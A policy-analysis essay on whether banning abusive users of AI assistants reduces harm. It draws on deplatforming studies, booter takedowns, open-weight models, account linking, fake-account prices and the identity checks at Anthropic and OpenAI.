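People who work in content moderation tend to think that most offenders are not persistent. An interviewee in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) who had studied repeat offending agreed that most people who break the rules do not reoffend. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) cites a finding that over two-thirds of the Reddit accounts that post extremely toxic content do so only occasionally. This fits the low reoffence rate among Roblox users with clean records, although the Reddit figure counts accounts rather than people.

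### What carries over to AI assistants

The finding most likely to hold for AI assistants is that warnings and pauses work better on first-time offenders than on habitual ones. It appears in both the Roblox experiments and the earlier test of Twitter's prompts, and it doesn't depend on an audience. A first warning or pause from an AI company will probably work best on people with clean records and have little effect on the few who already have many violations.

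Some suspended users of AI assistants will probably switch accounts, as some suspended Roblox players do. The problem may be worse for assistants, because their users lose less by switching than a player with an avatar and a list of friends. A 24-hour pause may not delay someone who has a second free account.

Warnings from an AI company would probably have a modest and temporary effect. The Twitter warnings relied on a public message about someone the recipient followed, which a private assistant can't reproduce. The Pigg Party messages are a better guide, and they failed with the users who were probably the most dangerous.

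Wikipedia's success in recognising evaders is harder to repeat with AI assistants. Wikipedia's evaders leave public text, and many return to the same articles, where other editors may remember them. An assistant's users can't see each other's conversations, but the company holds the text, and a fraudster who resumes the same scheme might be as recognisable as a returning Wikipedia editor. Someone who asks one dangerous question and leaves would provide very little text to compare. Searching for matches would also mean checking new customers' private conversations against those of banned users, which is much more intrusive than comparing public edits.

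Whether fair treatment helps suspended users reform is worth testing, since AI companies already handle appeals. A company could randomly give some suspended users a fuller explanation of what they did wrong and see whether fewer of them reoffend. Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of the Wikipedia evidence, where moderators chose whom to forgive.

AI companies could also copy the Roblox experiments almost exactly. For minor violations, they could randomly suspend some accounts for one day and others for three, then count further violations across all the accounts they believe belong to each person. Violations on days two and three by people suspended for three days would show how much abuse continues through other accounts during a suspension, though the count would miss any accounts the company had not linked to them.

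## Whether abuse falls or moves elsewhere

After a ban, a person can stop the abuse, continue it on the same service through another account, or take it to a different service. The company can sometimes detect when someone returns, but it can't easily tell people who stopped from people who moved to another service, because it sees no further activity from either group.

In the simple model of repeated abuse, a share s of the removed abuse moves elsewhere and does as much harm as before. It could do less harm, for example because the new service has a weaker model, or more, because nobody there intervenes. If it does h times as much harm, the net reduction is:

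(1 − A/L)(1 − sh)

Suppose bans cut abuse on a service by 93%, and 30% of the removed abuse moves elsewhere (both figures are invented). If the moved abuse does as much harm as it did before, the net reduction in harm is 65%. If it does half as much harm, the net reduction is 79%, and if it does three times as much, only 9%. The harm people do after moving therefore matters as much as the number who move.

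Most of the research is about social platforms that closed whole communities or removed community leaders. Ordinary members usually kept their accounts, so these studies are better evidence about the effects of losing a meeting place than about the effects of losing access to a service.

### Closing communities on Reddit

In the summer of 2015, Reddit closed several of its forums, called subreddits, for harassment. They included r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people and had over 150,000 subscribers, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum with over 20,000.

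*You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) followed the people who had posted in these two forums. It matched each one with a user from similar forums that stayed open, based on account age, number of posts and score from other users' votes.

| Group | Users | Stopped posting | Deleted account |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate | 22,211 | 21.2% | 12.0% |
| Matched users | 22,211 | 10.5% | 11.2% |
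| r/CoonTown | 3,347 | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Matched users | 3,347 | 15.7% | 13.4% |

Judging by the accounts that stopped posting, the closures drove away about 11% of r/fatpeoplehate users and 4% of r/CoonTown users. Some of those people may have come back under new names.

Among those who kept posting, use of hateful words fell by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown, relative to the matched users. But the researchers counted all their Reddit posts, including those in the two forums before they closed. Someone who used slurs only in r/CoonTown would show a drop of 100% without changing how they wrote anywhere else.

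The forums where former members became more active provide a better test. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,201 forums where r/fatpeoplehate users had at least doubled their activity, and 275 where r/CoonTown users had. Hateful language did not rise significantly in either group of forums, among the newcomers or the existing users. Former members also set up copycat forums, but Reddit closed them or they died out within weeks.

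Other users moved to Voat, a rival site, where Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate. They concluded that the ban had worked for Reddit but had probably not made the internet as a whole less hateful. The second conclusion is a judgement, since they measured hate speech only on Reddit.

On June 29, 2020, Reddit closed about 2,000 more forums. In *The Great Ban* (2024), Cima, Trujillo and colleagues followed 16,828 regular users of 15 popular ones, comparing their posts elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before the closures with those in the seven months after. Of these users, 15.6% stopped posting, and they had mostly been more toxic than those who stayed. Average toxicity, as scored by software, fell by 6.6% among the users who remained, but 5% of users became over 70% more toxic.

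The 15.6% is hard to interpret because it includes people who would have left anyway. In the 2015 study, between 10% and 16% of the matched users also stopped posting, although their forums stayed open. Some of the users who became much more toxic might also have done so without the ban.

*Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) studied the same 2020 closures, using more than 2.1 billion comments to compare about 189,000 users of the banned forums with people on the rest of Reddit. It counted only comments made outside the banned forums. After the closures, affected users' comments contained about 20% fewer slurs. The closures did not drive people away, and the heaviest users of the banned forums wrote 10% more comments elsewhere on the site.

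Di Lizia and Shevchenko still found a drop in slurs when they compared people within the same discussion, so the drop didn't come only from people moving to politer forums. The 20% figure is probably a better guide to how people changed than the 81% and 91% figures from 2015, because posts in the closed forums can't affect it.

### Moving a community to its own site

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two Reddit communities whose members moved together to replacement websites set up by their organisers. Members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, moved after Reddit stopped most of them from posting in February 2020. Members of r/Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who blamed women for their lack of relationships, moved after Reddit banned the forum in November 2017.

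The researchers collected posts from the 120 days before and after each move. The last row of the table divides their totals.

| | r/The_Donald | Its new site | r/Incels | Its new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who posted | 80,002 | 38,510 | 18,088 | 2,270 |
| Posts and comments | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | 358,000 | 411,000 |
| Average per person | 37 | 69 | 20 | 181 |

Far fewer people took part after the moves. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues fitted trend lines to the daily figures to estimate how much activity dropped at the moment of each move. Daily posts fell by an estimated 55% of their earlier average for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels, and both communities attracted fewer newcomers.

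Those drops overstate how much posting the sanctions prevented over the four months. Activity grew again on both new sites, and total posting was 10% lower for r/The_Donald and 15% higher for r/Incels. The comparison is imperfect because gaps in the Reddit data make the earlier totals too low, and the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 probably increased posting on the r/The_Donald site.

The people who moved had already been unusually active. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found 8,651 usernames on both r/The_Donald and its new site, and 286 on both r/Incels and its replacement. A typical one of these users posted 43% less after leaving r/The_Donald and 31% less after leaving r/Incels. The researchers therefore think that posts per person rose because less active members didn't move. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because these users made up only about 20% of the people on the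 new r/The_Donald site and 13% on the r/Incels replacement.

The posts on the r/The_Donald site also became more extreme. Among posts that mentioned the community's usual targets, such as Democrats, the share that software rated as toxic rose at first by 42% of its earlier average, then slowly declined. The matched users' own share of toxic posts rose by 32%, so the change didn't come only from milder members leaving. Toxicity didn't change significantly for r/Incels.

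### Parler and Facebook

Counting posts on two sites misses people who go elsewhere or only read. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) avoided both problems by using data from people paid to let the research company Nielsen track their internet use.

Parler was a social network associated with the American far right. Amazon stopped hosting it on January 11, 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and it stayed offline until late February. The researchers compared 344 people who had used Parler in December with 652 similar people who had used other fringe sites, such as Gab and Rumble, but had spent little or no time on Parler.

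On computers, the chance that a Parler user visited the site on a given day fell by 7.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group, while the chance of visiting another fringe site rose by 10.9 points. On phones, the first fell by 17.6 points and the second rose by 15.9. Total use of fringe sites did not change significantly, which corresponds to a value of s close to 1. The study measured visits during a few weeks of political crisis, so it doesn't show whether people read or wrote anything more extreme after they moved.

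Facebook's removals of hate organisations had a more encouraging result. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) examined six operations. In each one, Facebook removed several hundred core members at once. Both researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta. They followed 26,359 people who had seen or responded to the removed members' posts. Because the operations took place at different times, the researchers compared audiences that had already lost their leaders with audiences that had not.

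On average, people saw nearly half a hateful post less per day, a fall of about 10% from an average of 4.9. Their exposure fell even when the researchers excluded posts by the removed members. The audience members who had seen the most of the organisations' content viewed and wrote more hateful material at first, but within two months they were doing less of both than they would have without the removals.

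Thomas and Wahedi could not see what anyone did outside Facebook. They argue that the closest followers would have become less active on Facebook straight away if they had found the organisation on another platform. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, and little of it applies to the removed leaders, whom the study did not follow.

### Why the studies disagree

Parler's users had already sought out a fringe site and could easily find others like it. Many people in the Facebook audiences had probably come across hateful posts while using the site for something else, so they had little reason to look for more when the people supplying those posts disappeared. Thomas and Wahedi distinguish between organisations that push hate at an audience and users who seek it out. Someone who asks an assistant for help with a fraud is seeking out that help, so in this respect they resemble a Parler user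 more than a member of the Facebook audience.

The result also depends on whether a study measures the number of toxic posts or their share of all posts. When some members move to a new site, the number can fall while the share rises, even if nobody behaves differently. For example, a community might have 90 casual members and 10 committed ones, all of whom write 100 posts. If each casual member writes one toxic post and each committed member writes ten, the community has 190 toxic posts. If 18 casual and eight committed members then move and write exactly as before, the new site has only 98 toxic posts, but their share of all posts rises from 1.9% to 3.8%.

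A harassment forum's activity fell by about half after a campaign to force it offline, according to a study that HackerNoon republished. Roughly 87% of its casual users left, while half of the core members remained engaged.

Whether a ban appears to work also depends on how long researchers watch. *Challenges of Deplatforming Extremist Online Movements* analysed about 12 million posts from hate communities on eight platforms. It found that removing QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and the Boogaloos, an anti-government one, worked very well at first, but both movements later found ways to get their content back onto the same platforms.

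People may also be reluctant to leave a big platform because of who else is there. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023), which studied people who moved from Twitter to Gettr, a smaller network, suggests that the chance to interact with opponents may be part of Twitter's appeal for far-right users. Someone who uses a private assistant doesn't have this reason to stay, because no other users are in the conversation.

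### When people want a tool

Booters, which are sites that sell denial-of-service attacks, are a closer comparison for much AI misuse, because their customers want a working tool and care little about an audience. The attacks flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Customers need no technical skill, and prices start at a few dollars a month.

In December 2018, an international police operation seized the web addresses of 15 booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of data from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and found that attack traffic fell only temporarily. One booter quickly reopened at a new address.

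A bigger operation began in December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, half of all booters then operating. A second wave in May 2023 took another 13 addresses. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that over half of the first-wave sites returned, after a median of one day. All the second-wave booters returned, after a median of two days.

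The sites that returned had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% after the first wave but hardly at all after the second, and the effect lasted about six weeks at most. A 30% reduction for six weeks would prevent about 3.5% of a year's attacks.

Attacks recovered even though the reopened sites had lost most of their visitors, so many customers had probably found other booters. Vu and colleagues report that earlier takedowns had displaced customers in the same way. Discussions on underground forums showed that the police action still had some lasting effects, as users felt less safe and some operators had left the business.

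A much cheaper measure may have worked better for a while. Vu and colleagues describe a British campaign that ran from December 2017 to June 2018, cost only a few thousand pounds, and showed warning advertisements to people who searched online for attack services. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Because the campaign tried to reduce demand for attacks, its effect didn't depend on how many other booters were available.

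When a booter (a service that sells denial-of-service attacks) shuts down, its customers have to find another supplier, as does a user banned from an AI assistant. The banned user has more choice, because a ban closes one account and leaves every rival service open. However, another mainstream assistant may also refuse the request and ban the user, whereas another booter will sell the same attack.

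Research on offline crime suggests that displacement is usually partial. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit, such as security cameras. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and a fall in nearby crime in 27%. When crime moved to other places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

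That is a reason to doubt that all banned users will move to another service. But they may only have to open another website, whereas a burglar who moves to another neighbourhood has to travel and learn the area. Displacement from AI services could therefore be higher than the offline average.

### Other assistants and open-weight models

A banned user who moves to another company's assistant starts with no record of abuse there, unless the companies share information. The new company may take just as long to detect the abuse. If a user moves through five companies' assistants and each company takes ten days to ban them, they can abuse assistants for 50 days in total. Every company would record a return rate of zero, because the user never went back to a service after being banned.

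Open-weight models limit what bans can achieve, because no company controls them and users can alter them to remove refusals. The main question is how much worse the best of these models are than the ones a banned user has lost access to.

By late 2026, the best open-weight models were a few months behind the best proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index that combines several tests. On December 3, the best proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

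Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. The difference could mean that open-weight developers tune their models to the public tests. If so, the models may be less useful for unfamiliar work than their scores suggest.

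Few people have the hardware to run the largest models at home, but users can rent access. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Moonshot charged half as much for its model as Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5. Companies that rent out access can also ban abusive customers. But once a model's weights are public, any number of companies can offer it, and a customer banned by one can switch to another that is careless about abuse.

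Many kinds of abuse don't require the best model available, so it makes no difference that open-weight models lag by a few months. An open-weight model from a year ago could convincingly write romance scams, phishing emails, harassment and sexual stories about children. A ban can still stop people who won't bother to look for an alternative, but it can't keep a determined user from getting a model this capable.

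The lag matters more for tasks at the limit of what AI can do, such as finding new flaws in software or helping with biological weapons. If only the newest proprietary models can do something dangerous, banning a user may keep the ability from them for three to ten months, which gives others time to repair software or prepare defences. The delay doesn't help with abilities that open-weight models already have, which include serious hacking. A report from October 2026 on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an open-weight model that turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates.

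Groups that copy models through distillation are an exception. They want the outputs of a particular proprietary model, so an open-weight model is a poor substitute. They are more likely to return to the same service through new accounts, which keeps s low but r high.

No single AI company can measure s from its own records. The method from the Parler study might work. Researchers would track the internet use of a panel of people who agree to it, and see which assistants they visit after losing access to one. But few people in an ordinary panel will ever be banned for serious abuse, and the most dangerous people are unlikely to volunteer. Researchers would also need a way to record what participants do with models that run on their own computers.

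### Losing sight of a dangerous person

Some people argue that a company shouldn't ban a user who seems dangerous, because it will no longer be able to monitor them. While the account is open, the company's classifiers can flag a more specific threat, its staff can alert the police, and the assistant can encourage the person to get help. After a ban, the person may turn to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

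Police have used a similar approach. Vu and colleagues describe how, after the illegal online market AlphaBay closed, its users moved to another market, Hansa, which Dutch police were secretly monitoring. British police also set up fake booters and warned people who registered, and officers later visited some of them.

An open account can also help a dangerous person. The assistant might refuse a request for a weapon but answer innocent-looking questions that are useful for an attack, or its replies might make the person feel understood and justified. Monitoring also achieves nothing if nobody acts on the findings. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's reviewers looked at the attacker's first account but did not call the police.

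Whether a ban is safer than monitoring an open account depends on how often monitoring prevents attacks and whether the banned person can get the same help elsewhere. As a rough illustration with invented figures, suppose a person has a 10% chance of carrying out an attack without any help from AI, and a 12% chance if they keep using the assistant. If monitoring prevents one in five attacks, leaving the account open reduces the risk to 9.6%, slightly less than the 10% after a ban. If monitoring prevents only one in ten, the risk is 10.8%, and the ban is safer. But if the banned person gets the same help from another model, the risk after the ban is 12%, and leaving the account open is safer in both cases.

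The argument for keeping the account open is strongest when the company is likely to notice a threat and act on it, and when the user could easily get the same help elsewhere. The first condition is hard to meet because a company may have only an email address and a worrying conversation, while police can identify a suspect, get a warrant and knock on the door.

A company that keeps accounts open to monitor people who write about violence will also read a lot of private material from harmless users, because most of these people will never attack anyone. And the company would be serving people it believes to be dangerous, which would be hard to defend if one of them later used its answers in an attack.

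If the evidence is strong enough, the company can both ban someone and tell the police, so that somebody with the power to act knows about the person before they disappear from the company's records. The decision is harder when the evidence justifies a ban but not a referral. The company could then keep the account open for a short, fixed period with much stricter refusals, have staff review new flags quickly, and then either refer the person or close the account. This would limit both the help the person gets and the time the company spends watching them.

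### Moving cruelty to another model

If a banned user abuses another model instead of Claude, the value of the ban depends on why abusing models is bad. If abuse can harm Claude, it may also harm other companies' models, so the ban would protect Claude without necessarily reducing the total harm.

Total abuse could even rise. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home decides whether it can end a conversation, and no company will warn them or close their account. They could then continue the abuse for as long as they like, so h might be greater than 1.

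However, the harm would fall if the new model were less likely than Claude to have morally relevant experiences. That might be true of a small, simple model, but nobody knows how to make the comparison reliably.

If no current model can be harmed, moving abuse from one model to another does not affect any model's welfare. The remaining concern would be that users might become crueller to people with practice, which changing models would not prevent.

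Cruelty probably moves to other assistants less often than fraud does. People who insult an assistant because a bad answer angered them have little reason to look for another model to insult. Those who enjoy tormenting a machine that seems to suffer have more reason to move, and might prefer a model that reacts more dramatically than Claude does.

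## Recognising returning users and raising the cost of a new account

A banned user who wants to keep using the same service needs another account. The company can try to recognise that the new account belongs to the banned user, which is called account linking, or it can make accounts harder to get. The two measures work better together, because spotting and closing a replacement account wastes the money or effort the user spent to get it.

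### The evidence for a link

To link accounts, a company keeps some details of each account it bans and compares new accounts with them.

| Evidence | What the company compares | Why two different people might match |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, identity document, face | Many people share a name, and records contain errors |
| Payment | Card or billing details | Families and small firms share cards |
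| Device | Technical characteristics of the phone or computer | Relatives, pupils and library visitors share machines |
| Network | Internet address | A household or a whole university may use one address |
| Behaviour | Subjects, wording, times of use | People with the same job ask similar questions |

An identity document is the strongest evidence that a banned user has returned, but only if the company collected one for both accounts. If the banned account was free and held only an email address, the company has nothing to compare a new user's passport with.

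A shared phone number doesn't prove that two accounts belong to the same person. Google limits how many accounts people can create with each number, but its *Verify your account* suggests that people whose number is rejected use a relative's or friend's instead.

Evidence from behaviour improves as the person uses the new account, but the service can collect it only after they have started using the service again. The Wikipedia classifiers, for example, used three edits. A matching card or device can stop the person earlier, when they sign up.

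### When most flags are wrong

In an invented example, a service gains 1,000,000 new accounts, 5,000 of which belong to banned users. Its detector catches 80% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 4,000 accounts correctly and 9,950 wrongly, so about 71% of its flags are wrong despite the 1% false-positive rate.

If 1 in 200 new accounts belongs to a banned user, and a detector flags 80% of those accounts and 1% of honest newcomers, a flag raises the probability that an account belongs to a banned user from 0.5% to about 29%. For most flags to be right, the detector would have to flag fewer than about 0.4% of honest newcomers while still catching 80% of banned users.

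The share of wrong flags also depends on how many banned users come back. If 50,000 of the new accounts belonged to them, the same detector would flag 40,000 returning users and 9,500 others, and only 19% of its flags would be wrong. Since a company doesn't know how many come back, it would have to investigate a sample of flagged accounts to learn how often its detector was right.

A second check can make a flag much more reliable. Suppose the company asks everyone it has flagged for an identity document, and 90% of the returning users and 5% of the others fail the check or give up. Returning users are then 18 times as likely to fail or give up, so for someone who does, the odds of being a returning user rise from 80:199 to 1,440:199, a probability of about 88%. The table compares this with other ways of using the checks.

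| What the company does | Returning users kept out | Others kept out | Share kept out wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everyone it flags | 4,000 | 9,950 | 71% |
| Asks those it flags for a document | 3,600 | about 500 | 12% |
| Asks all new users for a document | 4,500 | 49,750 | 92% |
| Checks flagged users' payment cards, which repeats half the detector's mistakes | 3,600 | 4,975 | 58% |

Asking everyone for a document keeps out 900 more returning users than asking only the people the detector flags, but it also keeps out about 49,000 more honest users. Asking only flagged people is therefore much better unless each returning user is extremely dangerous.

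The last row shows why the second check needs to use different evidence. If the detector flags a woman because her banned brother used the same laptop, a check of payment cards may flag her again because the family shares a card. The second match would add little evidence that she is the banned user.

One match is therefore a poor reason to ban somebody, but it can justify asking for more evidence or temporarily applying stricter filters to the new account.

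### When a new account is worth buying

A ban deters a user if a working replacement account would cost more than the abuse is worth to them. Suppose each day of abuse is worth v to the user, an account lasts T days before the next ban, and opening one costs c in money and trouble. If the company closes a share q of replacement accounts before they are any use, the user needs to open 1/(1 − q) accounts, on average, to get one that works. Returning pays only if:

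vT > c/(1 − q)

Account linking raises q, faster detection shortens T, and document or payment checks raise c. The invented cases below show how they combine.

| Cost of an account | Closed before use | Working account lasts | Deters users who value a day of abuse at less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | None | 10 days | $0.10 |
| $20 | None | 10 days | $2 |
| $20 | 80% | 10 days | $10 |
| $20 | 80% | 1 day | $100 |

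Few people who insult a chatbot would pay $10 a day to do it, and many would be put off by five minutes of registration. A fraudster who earns $500 a day would return despite either, and someone planning an attack may not consider the money or time at all. Making new accounts more expensive or slower to create should therefore deter people who repeatedly insult a chatbot more than it deters determined fraudsters or attackers.

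The formula leaves out the account's other benefits to the user. A person who relies on an assistant for work may buy a replacement account for work and then resume the abuse, even if the abuse alone was never worth the price.

### What fake accounts sell for

Sellers offer ready-made accounts in bulk, so researchers can measure part of c by buying some. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts for *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), a ten-month study done with Google's help. The accounts cost $85 to $500 per thousand, or roughly 9 to 50 cents each. Accounts without a phone check were 10 to 100 times cheaper.

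Google disabled 68% of the first 2,217 accounts within a month. If that share was the same at every price, an account that lasted the month cost between 27 cents and $1.56. Disabling accounts roughly tripled the price of one that lasted, which is the effect of q in the formula.

During the study, the market price of accounts fell by 30% to 40% as sellers exploited a cheap supply of phone numbers. Google then restricted numbers from the providers that sellers abused most, and the price returned to its earlier level. The trade continued, and when the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts that April, they found that sellers had largely switched providers.

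Recent prices for phone verification, the text-message code a person needs to open an account, are still low. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks these prices daily. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), which introduced the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high Japanese and Australian prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification.

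The average price of a verification also differs between platforms, from about 10 cents for X and Instagram to 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Telegram and WhatsApp users can see which country another user's phone number comes from, so an influence operation has to buy local numbers. Other users can't see the number behind an AI assistant account, so verifications for assistants probably cost closer to what they do for X and Instagram.

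These prices are for a code, which doesn't always produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, codes from one big supplier worked 21% of the time, and codes from another worked over 90% of the time. If buyers had to pay for failures, 26-cent codes with a 21% success rate would cost about $1.24 per successful verification.

Even at 26 cents per account, phone checks can't do much against an organised group. Verifying the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's distillation case would have cost about $6,000. For an ordinary user who has lost an account, the larger obstacle may be having to find and trust a black-market seller.

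Laws may change prices more than a single company can. After Russia banned people from registering accounts on others' behalf, sellers stopped offering Russian verifications in September 2025. But they kept selling numbers from other countries, so buyers who didn't need a Russian number still had plenty of choice.

### Why honest newcomers pay too

Any charge or check on new accounts also affects people who have never been banned. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed that some burden on newcomers is unavoidable when people can change their names freely.

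In their model, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 points and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the past conduct under each name. Each round, a fixed share of players leaves for good and the same number of newcomers arrives.

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players who have to keep their names almost always cooperate, because others can punish a cheat in the next round. If players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer. Trusting newcomers would then reward cheating, so established players have to treat newcomers badly enough to make a fresh start unattractive. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues". In the version they analyse, established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway.

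"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large population where players can freely change identities and occasionally make mistakes. It proves that no arrangement achieves significantly more cooperation than one in which established players treat newcomers poorly until they earn a good reputation. If 10% of players leave in each round, the paper's formula puts the loss at about 5% of what everyone could have earned. That figure isn't an estimate for an AI service, where users mostly deal with a company instead of each other, but the same logic applies, because losing an account is no punishment if a new one is just as good.

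Many communities put newcomers at a disadvantage. Friedman and Resnick mention traders of Magic playing cards, who expected the person without a reputation to send their card first. They also quote a 1998 account of an online group for parents of premature babies. After the group learned that a member had invented her story, a coordinator began checking that people were parents, and the suspicion discouraged some newcomers.

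Google has similarly examined new accounts more closely than established ones, according to *registration for youtube, gmail over Tor*, a mailing-list post by Hearn (2012), who worked there. Hearn added that sellers sometimes charged more for aged accounts. An AI company could likewise give new accounts lower usage limits and stricter filters, then relax both after a few weeks of good behaviour. Honest newcomers would get worse service for those weeks, but most would probably prefer that to showing a passport.

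An entry fee is simpler but treats people unequally. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a given fee costs a wealthy player a hundredth as many points as it costs a poor one. Cheating once gains a player 1 extra point, so the fee must cost a wealthy player at least 1 point to deter them. The same fee would cost a poor player at least 100 points. With 10% of players leaving each round, an average stay is worth only about 10 points, so the fee would exclude all poor players, including honest ones.

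Paid subscriptions have the same problem. A price high enough to deter someone running a profitable fraud would be far more than students could afford.

Friedman and Resnick also mention a bond, a deposit that a user forfeits for bad behaviour. It would cost honest users less than a fee because they would get it back. They preferred fees partly because a bond needs a central authority to judge behaviour, but an AI company already makes such judgements when it bans people. However, a wrongly banned user would lose the deposit as well as the account, and a company that kept the deposit would profit from its own mistakes.

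### What Anthropic and OpenAI check

Anthropic began asking some Claude users to prove their identity in April 2026. According to the first version of its help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asked for a physical, government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie taken with a phone or webcam. Persona Identities, an outside company, collects and holds the images.

Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* compares two early versions of the page and shows that the main change was to the instructions for appeals. Anthropic later made larger changes. It extended the checks to businesses, which may have to give their legal name, address and registration number. It also now specifies that documents must not have expired and mentions only a phone for the selfie.

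Anthropic's identity checks apply to free and paid consumer accounts, under a framework set out in a privacy policy that took effect on July 8, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic doesn't ask everyone to verify. It may ask when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of what it calls routine integrity checks. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that Anthropic has not specified which uses lead to a request.

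Anthropic gives preventing abuse as one reason for the checks, but it hasn't said whether it compares new users' documents with those of banned users. Without that comparison, a banned user could pass by showing a genuine passport. The checks might still deter someone who doesn't want their name attached to the account, and they would make it easier for police to identify a user who returned anyway.

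Anthropic may use the checks at least as much to find other kinds of violation. Its help page has a section for people whose accounts it banned after verification, and early versions listed being under 18 and signing up from an unsupported location among the possible reasons for a ban.

According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company also occasionally asks for government identification and allows no exceptions when it does.

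Around November 2, 2026, OpenAI began limiting how many paid ChatGPT accounts people can use on one device or with one payment card. The German IT consultancy ctsd, in *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026), reports that OpenAI has not published the limits and that signing out of an account doesn't make room for another. It says the aim is to stop people from combining several cheap subscriptions to get a larger allowance, which has little to do with abuse such as fraud or violence.

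The limits may still hinder organised groups that run many paid accounts from the same equipment. They would do less to stop a banned individual who wants only one replacement account, unless OpenAI counts banned accounts toward the limit. They also don't cover free accounts.

On November 8, many people reported that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), says the closures were concentrated among accounts that shared cards or devices, resold access or had signed up in bulk. Some users said they had followed the rules but lost their accounts because the system had linked them to somebody already banned. OpenAI's support account told people how to appeal but did not explain the closures. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from the technology outlet Machine Heart (机器之心), says the reasons in circulation, including the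 new limits, were still speculation.

Neither company appears to have published data on how these checks affect the number of banned users who return. A company could measure the effect by applying a new check to a random half of the accounts it flags and comparing the amount of later abuse from each half.

Thomas and colleagues propose using the price of fake accounts as an early warning that defences are failing. Outside researchers could track the black-market price of ready-made Claude and ChatGPT accounts without any data from the companies, but they would have to allow for changes in demand. The Cambridge researchers found that the price of fake accounts rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the month before national elections, probably because more people wanted them.

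### Who loses from stricter checks

TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that Anthropic's document checks made some users fear that the company would store their data. Anthropic says it doesn't use the documents to train its models or share them for marketing, and that it never copies the images from Persona's systems to its own. Those promises cover the documents, but Anthropic can now connect a verified name to a person's conversations.

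Because Persona stores the images, a break-in at Anthropic wouldn't expose them directly, and Persona encrypts what it holds. But a company that verifies people for others is an attractive target. The harm from a breach could also last, since people can replace a stolen card but not their face. Deleting the images soon after each check would limit the damage, although recognising banned people later would require keeping some record of their documents.

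Document checks exclude some honest people. Anthropic accepts photo documents from most countries but not digital or temporary paper ones, so someone waiting to replace a lost passport may be unable to verify their identity. People whose verification fails can try again and then contact the company, which will review their case. That is better than OpenAI's policy of no exceptions, but it helps only if Anthropic's staff will accept other evidence.

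Shared devices and payment cards cause a different kind of exclusion. A family with one computer, or a small charity that pays for its staff's accounts with one card, may reach OpenAI's limits without doing anything wrong. A banned relative could also make everyone else in the house look suspicious. The company can reduce these mistakes by treating a shared device as a reason to look further, as in the invented example, and by telling people which link led to the ban so they can explain it in an appeal. However, actual evaders would also learn from this what to change.

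Many of these objections are weaker if the company requires a check only for risky capabilities. Anthropic does this for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. Everyone else can use Claude without applying, but with the standard restrictions in those fields. A banned security researcher who opened a new account would have to apply again to regain the adjusted safeguards. The programmes therefore make a replacement account less useful without making ordinary accounts harder to open.

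They don't help with abuse that needs no special capability. Someone can run a romance scam or torment the model with an ordinary account, without applying.

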